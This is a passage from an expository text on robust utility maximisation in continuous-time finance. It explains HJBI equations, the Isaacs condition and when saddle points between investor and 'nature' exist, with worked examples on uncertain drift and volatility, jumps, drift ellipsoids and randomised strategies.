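with the condition that $V(T,x)$ is the utility of wealth $x$ at the final date $T$. If the minimum comes first and the maximum second, the result is the *upper* HJBI equation. The first three names in the title belong to the equation for one decision-maker, and Rufus Isaacs's belongs to the version for two players who steer the same system against each other.

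The expression in square brackets is the *Hamiltonian*. *Value in mixed strategies for zero-sum stochastic differential games without Isaacs condition* (Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix, 2014) states the *Isaacs condition* for general games, which requires the max-min of the Hamiltonian to equal its min-max for every time, every state and every possible value of the derivatives. When this condition holds, the two equations are the same. For an investor who prefers more wealth and is averse to risk, it is enough that the equality holds when $V_x$ is positive and $V_{xx}$ is negative.

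### A stock with a drift of 4 to 10 per cent

Let the drift lie anywhere from 0.04 to 0.10 and the volatility anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25. For logarithmic utility, try a solution of the form $V(t,x)=\ln x+g\,(T-t)$ with a constant $g$. Then $xV_x=1$, $x^2V_{xx}=-1$ and $V_t=-g$, so the lower equation reduces to

$$g=\max_{\pi}\min_{(\mu,\sigma)}\Big[\pi\mu-\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2\Big].$$

The bracket is the average growth rate of log wealth. Time and wealth have dropped out, so one small game decides everything.

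For any positive share, nature's best reply is the lowest drift and the highest volatility. The investor therefore maximises $0.04\pi-\tfrac12\times0.0625\,\pi^2$, which gives $\pi=0.04/0.0625=0.64$ and $g=0.0128$. A negative share loses money on average, since every possible drift is positive. If nature moves first, the investor replies with $\mu/\sigma^2$ and gets a growth rate of $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This is lowest at the same corner, $(\mu,\sigma)=(0.04,0.25)$, where it is 0.0128, so the max-min and the min-max are equal.

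| Share in the stock | $\mu=0.04$, $\sigma=0.25$ | $\mu=0.04$, $\sigma=0.15$ | $\mu=0.10$, $\sigma=0.25$ | $\mu=0.07$, $\sigma=0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.0096 | 0.0116 | 0.0288 | 0.0204 |
| 0.64 | **0.0128** | 0.0210 | 0.0512 | 0.0366 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0288 | 0.0688 | 0.0500 |
| 1.75 | −0.0257 | 0.0355 | 0.0793 | 0.0613 |

The bold entry is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. An investor who trusted the middle of both ranges would borrow to hold 175 per cent of wealth in the stock, and under the worst model that investor's log wealth would shrink by 0.0257 a year. The robust investor is protected against this loss, but if the middle values are right, the robust investor's log wealth grows by 0.0366 a year instead of 0.0613.

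Greater risk aversion lowers the robust share but does not change the corner. With power utility and relative risk aversion $\gamma$, the same steps lead to a game with payoff $\pi\mu-\tfrac12\gamma\pi^2\sigma^2$. For $\gamma=2$, the robust share is 0.32.

If the range of drifts included zero, the set would contain a fair model and the robust share would be zero, as it was for the coin. *Optimal consumption and portfolio choice with ambiguity* (2014) describes the same pattern for an investor who also consumes along the way. In its model, the worst volatility is always the highest. The worst drift is the lowest if all drifts exceed the interest rate and the highest if all fall short of it. If the interest rate lies within the range of drifts, the investor stays out of the market.

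### From one instant to the whole game

So far the table shows a saddle point of a game that lasts an instant. The *verification argument* extends it to the whole period. For log utility it takes two lines. Log wealth at the final date is

$$\ln X_T=\ln x+\int_0^T\Big(\pi_t\mu_t-\tfrac12\pi_t^2\sigma_t^2\Big)dt+\int_0^T\pi_t\sigma_t\,dW_t ,$$

and the last integral averages to zero if the investor's positions are not too extreme. Fix nature's choice at $(0.04,0.25)$. The bracket is then at most 0.0128 at every instant, whatever the investor does and however the share depends on past prices. Now fix the investor's share at 0.64 instead. The bracket is then at least 0.0128 at every instant, even if nature keeps changing the drift and volatility. Hence, for every strategy $\pi$ and every model $P$ in the set,

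$$\mathbb E^{P^*}\big[\ln X_T^{\pi}\big]\;\le\;\ln x+0.0128\,T\;\le\;\mathbb E^{P}\big[\ln X_T^{0.64}\big],$$

where $P^*$ is the model with constant drift 0.04 and constant volatility 0.25. These are the two saddle-point inequalities. Over ten years, the guarantee is worth as much as multiplying wealth by 1.137 for certain.

Other utility functions need the function $V$ itself. Zawisza (2018), in *A Note on the Worst Case Approach for a Market*, gives a short version of the general proof. Write $\mathcal L^{\pi,\theta}V$ for the average rate at which $V$ changes along the wealth path when the investor holds $\pi$ and nature picks $\theta$. The proof needs a smooth $V$ with the right final value, and a pair $(\pi^*,\theta^*)$ at each time and state such that

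$$\mathcal L^{\pi,\theta^*}V\le0,\qquad \mathcal L^{\pi^*,\theta^*}V=0,\qquad \mathcal L^{\pi^*,\theta}V\ge0\qquad\text{for all }\pi,\theta .$$

Against $\theta^*$, the value $V$ does not rise on average along the path under any strategy, so no strategy has an expected utility above the starting value $V(0,x)$. Under $\pi^*$, $V$ does not fall on average whatever nature does, so expected utility is at least $V(0,x)$. The discrete-time proof for robust Markov decision processes has the same two steps. The continuous-time proof also requires the largest value of $V$ along the path to have a finite expectation, which ensures that the random part of the path averages to zero.

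Zawisza applies the argument to a market where the interest rate moves randomly but tends back towards some level. Nature may distort the drifts without limit. The payoff at each instant is linear in the distortion, so nature could make it arbitrarily low unless the investor's portfolio makes the coefficient of the distortion zero. The robust portfolio does this, much as the robust coin in the urn bet made expected utility independent of the urn's contents.

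In Zawisza's example with a stock, a bank account and a bond that matures somewhat after the investor's horizon, the formula gives no stock and a bond share of

$$\frac{1-e^{-\kappa(T-t)}}{1-e^{-\kappa(T'-t)}},$$

where $\kappa$ is the speed at which the interest rate returns to its level, $T$ the horizon and $T'$ the bond's maturity. With $\kappa=0.2$, ten years to go and a twelve-year bond, the investor holds 95 per cent in the bond and the rest in the bank. Earlier results by Bernt Øksendal and Agnès Sulem, for a market without a random interest rate, had such an investor put everything in the bank, with a worst-case model under which no asset earns more than the bank account on average. In Zawisza's worst case the bond does earn more. That is reasonable, since a bank account is riskless only from one instant to the next, and a bond that matures near the horizon is the safer way to hold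 wealth until then.

### Why a rectangle is enough

The Isaacs condition held in the example because the Hamiltonian, $\pi\mu\,xV_x+\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2x^2V_{xx}$, is linear in the pair $(\mu,\sigma^2)$ for a fixed share $\pi$ and, since $V_{xx}$ is negative, concave in $\pi$ for a fixed pair. Sion's theorem therefore applies whenever the possible pairs form a compact convex set. The share can be unbounded because the theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact.

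The investor's ranges, 0.04 to 0.10 for drift and 0.15 to 0.25 for volatility, form a rectangle in $(\mu,\sigma)$. They also form a rectangle in $(\mu,\sigma^2)$, with the variance running from 0.0225 to 0.0625, so the set is convex in both coordinate systems. But a slanted line in $(\mu,\sigma)$ becomes a curve in $(\mu,\sigma^2)$, which is not convex, so a set that links a higher drift to a higher volatility can lose the saddle point.

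Variance is the natural coordinate for the same reason that probability was for the coin. If nature switches very quickly between two pairs, spending half the time on each, the stock behaves as if it had the average drift and the average variance, but not the average volatility.

For a risk-lover with positive $V_{xx}$, the Hamiltonian is convex in the share, so the theorem no longer applies, as with the bettor whose utility was $w^2$.

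### Stocks that jump

Real prices also jump. Neufeld and Nutz (2016), in *Robust Utility Maximization with Lévy Processes*, prove a general theorem that includes jumps. A *Lévy process* is a random path whose movements over separate intervals of equal length are independent and have the same distribution. It is determined by its *triplet*, which consists of a drift $b$, a variance $c$ and a measure $F$ of how often jumps of each size occur. The investor has logarithmic or power utility and knows only a set $\Theta$ of possible triplets, from which nature may pick a different one at each instant.

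For log utility and one stock, the one-instant payoff of holding a share $y$ is

$$g(y)=yb-\tfrac12y^2c+\int\big[\ln(1+yz)-y\,h(z)\big]F(dz),$$

where $z$ is the size of a jump and $h$ is a fixed function that settles how much of the jumps' average effect the drift $b$ already includes. The payoff is again linear in the triplet $(b,c,F)$ and concave in the share. So if $\Theta$ is convex and suitably bounded, and the permitted shares form a compact convex set, Sion's theorem gives equal max-min and min-max values for the instant. Neufeld and Nutz prove that the values are then equal for the whole problem too, and that some constant share is optimal. If $\Theta$ is also compact, there is a saddle point, in which the worst-case model is a Lévy process with a constant triplet.

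For log utility, the verification argument extends the result from each instant to the whole period, because expected log wealth is the expected integral of $g$ over time. Power utility is harder. An investor who knows that the triplet will change at random usually wants to hedge against the changes, so the best strategy for such a model has no simple form. Neufeld and Nutz avoid this problem by proving that the worst case among the Lévy processes is also the worst among all the models, so letting the triplet vary does not make the worst case any worse. They contrast this with option pricing under uncertain volatility, where the worst-case volatility can depend on the path unless the option's payoff is convex or concave.

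In one of their examples, the stock price occasionally jumps to double its value, at a rate of $\lambda$ times a year, and the drift already includes the average gain from these jumps. The worst case combines the lowest drift, the highest variance and the highest jump rate. More frequent jumps are worse because, with the total drift fixed, they lower the return between jumps and so add risk for the same average. With a drift of 0.04 and a variance of 0.0625, their formula gives a share of 0.64 when there are no jumps. If doubling may happen as often as once in fifty years, the robust share falls to 0.53 and the guaranteed growth rate from 0.0128 to 0.0103.

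The worst-case model need not be unique. Suppose the investor cannot sell short, every possible drift is negative or zero, and the stock price has no jumps. The robust share is then 0, and it forms a saddle point with every constant model in the set. The investor's wealth does not depend on the stock, so every model gives the same expected utility.

Constant saddle points also appear in related problems. *Optimal investment and consumption with forward preferences and uncertain parameters* (2018) studies an investor whose preferences evolve forward in time instead of being tied to a fixed final date. The robust share, the worst drift and the worst volatility are all constant, and only the consumption rate varies over time. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy-Entropy Duality* (2026) applies the same two steps, the Isaacs condition and then verification, to a penalised problem.

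### Ellipsoids of drifts

Drifts are much harder to estimate than volatilities, so many papers take the volatilities as known. Sass and Westphal (2021), in *Robust Utility Maximizing Strategies under Model Uncertainty and their Convergence*, consider several stocks whose drifts form a vector $\mu$ somewhere in the ellipsoid

$$K=\big\{\mu:(\mu-\nu)^{T}\Gamma^{-1}(\mu-\nu)\le\kappa^2\big\}.$$

The vector $\nu$ is an estimate, the matrix $\Gamma$ gives the shape of the ellipsoid, and $\kappa$ gives its size. A confidence region for estimated drifts has this form. If the ellipsoid is large enough to include a drift equal to the interest rate for every stock, the robust investor holds no stock. Sass and Westphal therefore require the fractions of wealth held in stocks to add up to a fixed number $h>0$, a kind of rule that some mutual funds face.

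They first find the best permitted portfolio for each drift vector, then the drift vector $\mu^*$ for which that best portfolio does worst. This solves only the min-max problem. To show that the same pair solves the max-min problem, they prove that the robust portfolio $\pi^*$ is a positive multiple of $\Gamma^{-1}(\nu-\mu^*)$. This makes $\pi^*$ perpendicular to the surface of the ellipsoid at $\mu^*$, so $\mu^*$ is the point of the ellipsoid at which the portfolio's average return is lowest. Since $\pi^*$ is also the best portfolio for $\mu^*$, the two form a saddle point.

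Suppose two independent stocks have volatilities of 0.15 and 0.25 and an estimated drift of 0.07 each. The investor has log utility and $h=1$, so all wealth is in stocks. Let $K$ be a disc of radius $\kappa$ around the estimated drift vector.

| Radius $\kappa$ | Share in the calmer stock | Share in the riskier stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
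| 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With a radius of 0.03, the worst drifts are about 0.044 for the calmer stock and 0.054 for the riskier one. Nature lowers the drift most for the stock that the investor holds most of, which pushes the investor towards equal shares. Sass and Westphal prove that as $\kappa$ grows, the robust portfolio converges to equal shares for a ball and to $h\,\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf 1/(\mathbf 1^{T}\Gamma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$ for a general ellipsoid, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The limit does not depend on the volatilities. They offer this result as an explanation for the popularity of spreading money evenly, but it applies only to investors who have to stay invested, since others would hold no stock under that much doubt.

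The ellipsoid in that theorem stays fixed. In a follow-up, *Robust Utility Maximization in a Multivariate Financial Market with Stochastic Drift*, Sass and Westphal (2021) let the drift move at random and let the ellipsoid move and shrink as information arrives. Because the investor does not know the later ellipsoids in advance, at each date they assume the worst drift in the current ellipsoid for the rest of the period, solve that problem, and solve it again when the ellipsoid changes. Sass and Westphal prove a minimax theorem for each of these local problems. This gives a saddle point at every date, which is weaker than a single saddle point for the whole period. In their simulations, extra information lowers the worst-case expected utility of an investor who trusts the latest estimate, and an investor needs the robust strategy to benefit from it.

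### Unknown rates of illness and death

The same reasoning applies to risks unrelated to share prices. In *Robust Control for Marked Point Processes under Transition-Rate Uncertainty* (July 2026), Desmettre and Hornung consider a person who moves between finitely many states, such as healthy, disabled and dead, and who chooses how much to consume and how much insurance to buy. The person knows only a lower and an upper bound on the rate of each possible move between states, and both bounds may depend on the person's whole history, such as how long a disability has lasted.

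Wealth and the current state do not contain all the relevant information because of that dependence on history, so a partial differential equation is no longer enough. Desmettre and Hornung instead use a *backward stochastic differential equation*, which starts from the final payoff and works back along every possible history. The verification argument then takes the form of a *martingale optimality principle*, which gives a sufficient condition for a strategy to be optimal.

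The worst-case value of each rate is always one of its two bounds, because the one-instant payoff is linear in each rate. In the valuation of insurance contracts, for example, the worst case uses the upper bound for moves that increase what the insurer must set aside and the lower bound for moves that reduce it. For power utility, Desmettre and Hornung find explicit formulas for the robust consumption and insurance, which have the same form as in the ordinary problem with known rates but use the worst-case rates instead.

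### When it matters who reacts

If the Isaacs condition fails, the lower and upper equations have different solutions. Suppose a fund's rules require a log investor to hold either all wealth in a stock or an equal short position, $\pi=1$ or $\pi=-1$, but allow switching at any time without cost. The volatility is 0.2, and the drift is either 0.05 or −0.05. The instantaneous payoff is $\pi\mu-0.02$, which has the same form as the urn bet.

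In the lower equation, nature always picks the drift with the opposite sign to the position, and the growth rate is −0.07. In the upper equation, the investor always picks the position that suits the drift, and the growth rate is 0.03. Which rate is right depends on who can react to whom, which in continuous time means reacting after an infinitely short delay. Buckdahn and colleagues explain that dynamic programming does not generally apply when both players fix their choices for the whole period. Game theorists instead let one or both players use a *strategy*, which is a rule for responding to what the other has done so far. Buckdahn and colleagues let both players use strategies that react with a small delay. The side that has to commit to its strategy first is at a disadvantage, and this produces the two values.

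Each value is the only solution of its own equation within a wide class of functions. The solutions may be *viscosity solutions*, which are generalised solutions that can have kinks, where the derivatives in the equation do not exist. So when the Isaacs condition makes the two equations identical, the two values must be equal. Equal values do not guarantee a saddle point, and verifying one also requires strategies that attain the maximum and the minimum at each instant, and a wealth process that can follow them.

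A maxmin investor commits first, so the relevant value is that of the game in which nature reacts. Talay and Zheng (2002), in *Worst case model risk management*, studied an early game of this sort in which a trader tries to reduce risk and the market tries to increase it. They proved that the game's value is the unique viscosity solution of an HJBI equation. Neufeld and Nutz describe this value as the lower one and add that such problems have no saddle point in general. By the usual convention, the lower value lets the minimiser react. The minimiser here is the trader, whereas an investor who maximises utility would react in the upper value. In terms of utility, Talay and Zheng therefore solved the min-max problem. The min-max and max-min values are equal where the Isaacs condition holds, as for the stock with a drift of 4 to 10 per cent. For the fund that must be long or short, the min-max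 value is a growth rate of 0.03, but the investor can guarantee only −0.07.

### Tossing coins in continuous time

Randomising can restore a single value, as it did for the urn. *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions* (2012) proves this for games without random noise, and Buckdahn and colleagues extend the result to games driven by Brownian motion. They divide the period into short intervals. At the start of each, both players choose at random, using separate devices, and neither sees the other's draw until the interval ends. As the intervals shrink, the lower and upper values converge to the same function.

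That function is the unique viscosity solution of an HJBI equation in which each side picks a probability distribution over its choices and the Hamiltonian is averaged over both distributions. The averaged Hamiltonian is linear in each distribution, and the distributions over a compact set of choices form a compact convex set, so the Isaacs condition holds. In the fund example, the investor tosses a fair coin in each interval to choose between the long and short positions, and the growth rate is −0.02. The coin tosses remove the loss of 0.05 from nature's reaction but not the loss of 0.02 from risk, because the long and short positions have the same variance.

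Sîrbu (2013), in *On martingale problems with continuous-time mixing and values of zero-sum games*, reaches the same equation without intervals. Each player chooses a distribution that may depend on the past path of the state, and draws from it afresh at every instant. Nobody could do this literally, so Sîrbu describes only its effect, which is that the state moves with the drift and the variance averaged over both players' distributions. He proves that this game has a value. His strategies come arbitrarily close to a saddle point, but the class of strategies for which he can define the game does not contain a saddle point. His theorem assumes a bounded payoff, so it does not cover log utility, though the calculation at each instant is the same.

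A risk-averse investor who can hold any share does not need to randomise, just as the bettor with divisible stakes did not. Randomisation by nature also leaves this investor's guarantee unchanged, as convexification did in a single decision. The randomised equation is therefore equivalent to the lower equation for this investor, and solving it gives the correct guarantee even when the set of drifts and volatilities is not convex and the original game has no saddle point.

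## Why can unknown volatility destroy the saddle point?

When the possible drifts and volatilities formed a rectangle, the Isaacs condition held, and the worst case was the lowest drift with the highest volatility. The saddle point can disappear when some other part of the payoff rises in proportion to volatility. The simplest example is an investor who does not know a stock's volatility but knows its drift per unit of volatility.

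### A known ratio of drift to volatility

A log investor knows that the drift of a stock is always $0.4\sigma$ but knows only that the volatility $\sigma$ lies between 0.15 and 0.30. The interest rate is zero, and nature can change $\sigma$ at any time. If the investor holds a share $\pi$ of wealth in the stock, log wealth grows at the average rate

$$0.4\,\sigma\pi-\tfrac12\sigma^2\pi^2=0.08-\tfrac12(\sigma\pi-0.4)^2 .$$

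The product $\sigma\pi$ is the volatility of the investor's whole portfolio. The investor wants it to be exactly 0.4 and loses half the square of any deviation from that value.

If nature moves first, the investor sees $\sigma$ and holds $0.4/\sigma$, which is 2.67 at the lowest volatility and 1.33 at the highest. The growth rate is then 0.08 for every $\sigma$, so the min-max is 0.08.

If the investor moves first, nature picks whichever end of the range takes $\sigma\pi$ farther from 0.4. The best share makes the two misses equal:

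$$0.4-0.15\pi=0.30\pi-0.4,\qquad \pi=\frac{0.8}{0.45}\approx1.78 .$$

The portfolio's volatility is then 0.267 or 0.533, which is 0.133 from the optimal 0.4 in both cases, and the growth rate is $0.08-\tfrac12(0.133)^2\approx0.0711$. A larger share lowers the growth rate at $\sigma=0.30$ and a smaller one lowers it at $\sigma=0.15$, so 0.0711 is the max-min value. Over ten years, the gap of 0.0089 between this and 0.08 amounts to about 9 per cent of wealth.

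| Share in the stock | $\sigma=0.15$ | $\sigma=0.225$ | $\sigma=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 0.0600 | 0.0750 | 0.0800 |
| 1.78 | 0.0711 | 0.0800 | 0.0711 |
| 2.67 | 0.0800 | 0.0600 | 0 |

No entry is both the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. The robust share, 1.78, is optimal at the middle volatility, 0.225, but that volatility is not the worst case for this share.

The possible pairs of drift and variance, $(0.4\sigma,\sigma^2)$, run from $(0.06,\,0.0225)$ to $(0.12,\,0.09)$ along a parabola. The point halfway between the ends is $(0.09,\,0.0563)$, but the only model with a drift of 0.09 has a variance of 0.0506. The set is therefore not convex, and Sion's theorem does not apply. For a range from $\sigma_-$ to $\sigma_+$, the gap as a fraction of the min-max is

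$$\left(\frac{\sigma_+-\sigma_-}{\sigma_++\sigma_-}\right)^2 .$$

This is one ninth here, and one hundredth if the investor knows that $\sigma$ lies between 0.18 and 0.22.

Unknown volatility does not destroy the saddle point when the possible pairs of drift and variance lie on a straight line. If the drift is a known positive constant, the worst case is the highest volatility. If the drift is always twice the variance, a share of 2 is optimal under every model, and the worst case is the lowest volatility. Neufeld and Nutz mention earlier work that finds a saddle point even though the uncertainty about the drift depends on the volatility in a specific way.

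### Mixing the two extreme volatilities

Convexification lets nature fill in the curve without lowering the robust investor's guarantee. Suppose nature switches rapidly between the two extreme volatilities. At a share of 1.78 the growth rate is 0.0711 under either volatility, and therefore under every mixture of the two. For a saddle point, 1.78 must also be the best reply to the mixture. A slightly larger share raises the growth rate by 0.02 per unit when $\sigma=0.15$ and lowers it by 0.04 per unit when $\sigma=0.30$. These effects cancel if nature gives 0.15 a weight of $\tfrac23$ and 0.30 a weight of $\tfrac13$.

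With these weights, the average drift is $\tfrac23\times0.06+\tfrac13\times0.12=0.08$ and the average variance is $\tfrac23\times0.0225+\tfrac13\times0.09=0.045$. The best share is $0.08/0.045\approx1.78$, and the growth rate is

$$\frac{0.08^2}{2\times0.045}\approx0.0711 .$$

The min-max has fallen to the max-min, and the mixture and the share of 1.78 form a saddle point.

The mixture behaves like a stock with a drift of 0.08 and a volatility of $\sqrt{0.045}\approx0.212$. Its ratio of drift to volatility is 0.377, so it lies outside the original set, where every model has a ratio of 0.4. The ratio falls because the mixture's drift is 0.4 times the average volatility, 0.20, while its volatility is the square root of the average variance, 0.212. Any mixture of different volatilities lowers the ratio.

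The investor could instead close the gap by allowing every drift from 0.06 to 0.12 with every volatility from 0.15 to 0.30. The worst case would then be a drift of 0.06 with a volatility of 0.30, and the guaranteed growth rate would be only 0.02. But this larger set includes models that the investor can rule out from what they know about the ratio.

### Who sees the volatility first

An investor can estimate volatility from prices much faster than drift. Squared returns over $n$ short intervals estimate the variance with a relative standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. With one return for each of 390 minutes of trading, this is about 7 per cent, small enough to easily distinguish a volatility of 0.15 from one of 0.30. For a stock with a volatility of 0.2, the standard error of the estimated drift is 0.06 after eleven years.

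In a continuous-time model, the investor can work out past volatility exactly from the price path. If nature had to choose a constant $\sigma$, the investor would learn it immediately, hold $0.4/\sigma$ and get a growth rate of 0.08 under every model, so there would be no gap. The gap of 0.0089 exists only if nature can change $\sigma$ after the investor has set the share and before the investor can adjust it.

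Suppose that nature can reset $\sigma$ only at the start of each trading day and the investor needs the first tenth of the day to measure it. Holding 1.78 for that tenth and $0.4/\sigma$ for the rest of the day guarantees a growth rate of 0.0791. The guarantee falls to 0.0711 only if nature switches faster than the investor can respond. Sîrbu similarly notes that in games without the Isaacs condition, the player who commits first needs to randomise continuously in time. In the min-max, nature commits first, and it needs to randomise this way because the investor can exploit any volatility that it holds for a while.

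Matoussi, Possamaï and Zhou (2012), in *Robust Utility Maximization in Non-dominated Models with 2BSDEs*, study a model in which the drift is known and the volatility lies between two bounds. The investor can see the current volatility, which is computed from the path, and may base the position on it. For exponential, power and logarithmic utility, they prove that the max-min equals the min-max.

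The proof first solves the robust problem with a *second-order backward stochastic differential equation*, a backward equation that must hold under all the models at once. It then compares the result with the best the investor could do under each model separately. The theorem covers some non-convex restrictions on the investor's positions, so it does not rely on the usual convexity argument. In the known-ratio example, an investor with the same information would always hold $0.4/\sigma$ and get 0.08. The guarantee of 0.0711 is for a different game, in which the investor has to commit first.

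Even when the max-min and min-max values are equal, a worst-case model may not exist, because the set of models in Matoussi and colleagues may not contain all its limits. In their simplest examples, with a constant drift and no restrictions on positions, the worst case exists and is the highest volatility throughout. In another example, higher volatility makes the stock a worse investment but tends to increase a final payment that the investor also receives. As the drift rises over time, the worst volatility moves from the lower bound through intermediate values to the upper bound. They say that this example has no real financial significance, but it shows that the worst volatility need not be at either end of the range.

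### A factor that the investor cannot trade

A rectangle of drifts and volatilities can also fail to give a saddle point if the investor uses the stock to hedge something else. In the model of Tevzadze and Toronjadze, the second risk is a factor $Y$ that nobody can trade, such as an economic indicator. It affects the interest rate $r(Y)$ and a known part $b(Y)$ of the stock's drift above that rate. Nature adds an unknown part $\mu$ to the drift and chooses the volatility $\sigma$, with $(\mu,\sigma)$ anywhere in the rectangle $K=[\mu_-,\mu_+]\times[\sigma_-,\sigma_+]$. With a share $\pi$ in the stock, wealth $X$ and the factor follow

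$$dX=X\big[r\,dt+\pi(b+\mu)\,dt+\pi\sigma\,dW\big],\qquad dY=\beta\,dt+\rho\,dW+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,dW^{\perp}.$$

Here $\beta(Y)$ is the factor's drift, $W$ and $W^\perp$ are independent Brownian motions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the movements of the stock and the factor.

The investor's value $V(t,x,y)$ now depends on the factor as well as on wealth. The terms of the Hamiltonian that contain $\pi$ are

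$$\pi(b+\mu)\,xV_x+\tfrac12\pi^2\sigma^2x^2V_{xx}+\rho\,\pi\sigma\,xV_{xy}.$$

The last term comes from the covariance between wealth and the factor. It is positive when the investor gains from having more wealth in the states where the stock does well, so that the stock insures against the factor. The insurance per unit invested is proportional to $\sigma$.

Dividing by $xV_x$ and writing $\kappa=\rho V_{xy}/V_x$ and $\gamma=-xV_{xx}/V_x$ (relative risk aversion) gives

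$$\pi\,(b+\mu+\kappa\sigma)-\tfrac12\gamma\,\pi^2\sigma^2 .$$

The hedging benefit $\kappa\sigma$ acts like the drift of $0.4\sigma$ in the first example, and the two games are identical when $b+\mu=0$, $\kappa=0.4$ and $\gamma=1$. The payoff is linear in the triple $(\mu,\sigma,\sigma^2)$, but the possible triples form a curved sheet even though $K$ is a rectangle. Tevzadze and Toronjadze conclude that the problem has no saddle point in general if nature must choose a single pair $(\mu,\sigma)$.

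They therefore let nature use *generalised controls*, which are probability distributions $\nu$ over $K$ that can change from instant to instant. They interpret $\nu$ as the distribution of the drift and volatility given everything the investor has observed, so mixing stands for changes that the investor cannot predict. Under $\nu$, the stock has the average drift and the average variance, while its covariance with the factor depends on the average volatility. Its correlation with the factor is therefore

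$$\rho\,\frac{\mathbb E_\nu[\sigma]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_\nu[\sigma^2]}} .$$

Mixing volatilities of 0.15 and 0.30 with weights $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$ lowers the correlation to 94 per cent of $\rho$. The stock becomes a less reliable hedge, just as mixing lowered the ratio of drift to volatility in the first example.

The Hamiltonian is linear in $\nu$ and, when $V_{xx}$ is negative, concave in $\pi$. To prove that a saddle point exists at each instant, Tevzadze and Toronjadze first restrict the investor's position to a bounded interval and let both sides randomise, so that a minimax theorem for compact sets applies. Because the Hamiltonian is concave in $\pi$, the investor does not need to randomise. Tevzadze and Toronjadze then let the interval grow without limit. As with any convexification, the max-min is the same as in the original problem.

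### The worst mixture and its equation

If the investor replies optimally to $\nu$, the payoff is

$$\frac{\big(b+\mathbb E_\nu[\mu]+\kappa\,\mathbb E_\nu[\sigma]\big)^2}{2\gamma\,\mathbb E_\nu[\sigma^2]} .$$

For a given average volatility, the worst case has the highest possible average variance, so it uses only the two extreme volatilities. If the average volatility is $s$ and the midpoint of the range is $\sigma_M$, its average variance is $2\sigma_Ms-\sigma_-\sigma_+$. Assuming that $b+\mu$ is never negative, Tevzadze and Toronjadze prove that some worst-case distribution has this form, combined with a single drift at one end of the drift range.

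When $\kappa$ is positive, the worst drift is the lowest, and the worst average volatility is

$$s=\frac{b+\mu_-}{\kappa}+\frac{\sigma_-\sigma_+}{\sigma_M},$$

unless this exceeds $\sigma_+$, in which case nature chooses $\sigma_+$ for certain. The next table applies these formulas to an investor with a relative risk aversion of 2. The stock's excess drift $b+\mu$ lies between 0.04 and 0.10 and its volatility between 0.15 and 0.30.

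| Hedging coefficient $\kappa$ | Worst excess drift | Worst volatility | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.30 with weight ⅔, 0.15 with weight ⅓ | 1.78 |

For $\kappa$ up to 0.4, the game at each instant has a saddle point without mixing. Above that level, the highest volatility would make the stock too good a hedge, so nature mixes. The robust share is then $\kappa/(\gamma\sigma_M)$, because this is the only non-zero share that gives the same payoff at both extreme volatilities. It does not depend on the drift.

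If $\kappa$ is moderately negative, the stock's drift and its effect on the hedge work against each other. At $\kappa=-0.4$, nature can make them cancel exactly, for instance by choosing an excess drift of 0.08 and a volatility of 0.20, and the robust investor holds no stock.

With the worst mixture filled in, the HJBI equation is

$$V_t+\tfrac12V_{yy}+\beta V_y+rxV_x+\min_{(\mu,\sigma)\in K}\frac{\big((b+\mu)V_x+\rho\sigma V_{xy}\big)^2}{-2\,(2\sigma_M\sigma-\sigma_-\sigma_+)\,V_{xx}}=0,$$

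where $V$ at the final date is the utility of wealth. In this equation, $\sigma$ stands for the average volatility of the mixture. If nature had to name a single volatility, the denominator would contain $\sigma^2$ in place of $2\sigma_M\sigma-\sigma_-\sigma_+$. The two expressions agree at $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$, but between them $2\sigma_M\sigma-\sigma_-\sigma_+$ is larger, because it is the straight line that joins the ends of the curve $\sigma^2$. This replacement is the only change that mixing makes to the equation in which nature moves first.

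For power utility $x^q/q$, the solution has the form $V=\tfrac{x^q}{q}e^{u(t,y)}$, so $\kappa=\rho u_y$ and the problem no longer depends on wealth. Tevzadze and Toronjadze prove that the remaining equation for $u$ has a smooth solution, assuming among other things that $b$ is constant outside a bounded range of the factor. This solution gives both the robust strategy and the worst mixture at every date. If the factor affects neither the drift nor the interest rate, $u$ does not depend on it, so the hedging term disappears and the worst case is the lowest drift and the highest volatility. For a log investor, $V_{xy}$ is zero, so both results hold even when the factor affects the drift or the interest rate.

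### Preferences that evolve forward

The same method works for an investor with no fixed final date. Chong and Liang (2024), in *Robust forward investment and consumption under drift and volatility uncertainties*, start from the investor's current utility function and let it evolve with the market. The investor knows each stock's market-wide volatility but not its stock-specific volatility or its drift. The stock-specific movements are correlated with other risks, which the investor cannot fully hedge. As in Tevzadze and Toronjadze's model, this correlation adds a term proportional to $\rho\pi\sigma$ to the Hamiltonian.

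Chong and Liang do not require the set of possible volatilities to be an interval. They let nature mix volatilities in an *auxiliary market* and prove that the Hamiltonian there has a saddle point. They then prove that the resulting investment and consumption strategies are also robust in the original market, where nature has to choose a single volatility at each instant. These strategies depend on the volatility that has actually occurred so far, not on a randomised past, and guard against the worst mixture for the next instant.

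No mixing was necessary in the earlier paper on forward preferences, *Optimal investment and consumption with forward preferences and uncertain parameters*. The coefficient that describes how the investor's preferences evolve was deterministic, so the investor had nothing to hedge. In the 2024 model, this coefficient is random.

Chong and Liang give two reasons for the loss of the saddle point. Models with different volatilities are *mutually singular*, meaning that they assign probability one to disjoint sets of price paths, and the market is incomplete, so the investor cannot hedge every risk. Neither feature is enough by itself. The models in the rectangle with no factor are also mutually singular, but that problem has a saddle point. In the last table, the market is incomplete, but nature needs to mix only when $\kappa$ exceeds 0.4. Incompleteness is also not necessary, because the investor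 with the known ratio can trade the only source of risk and still faces a gap.

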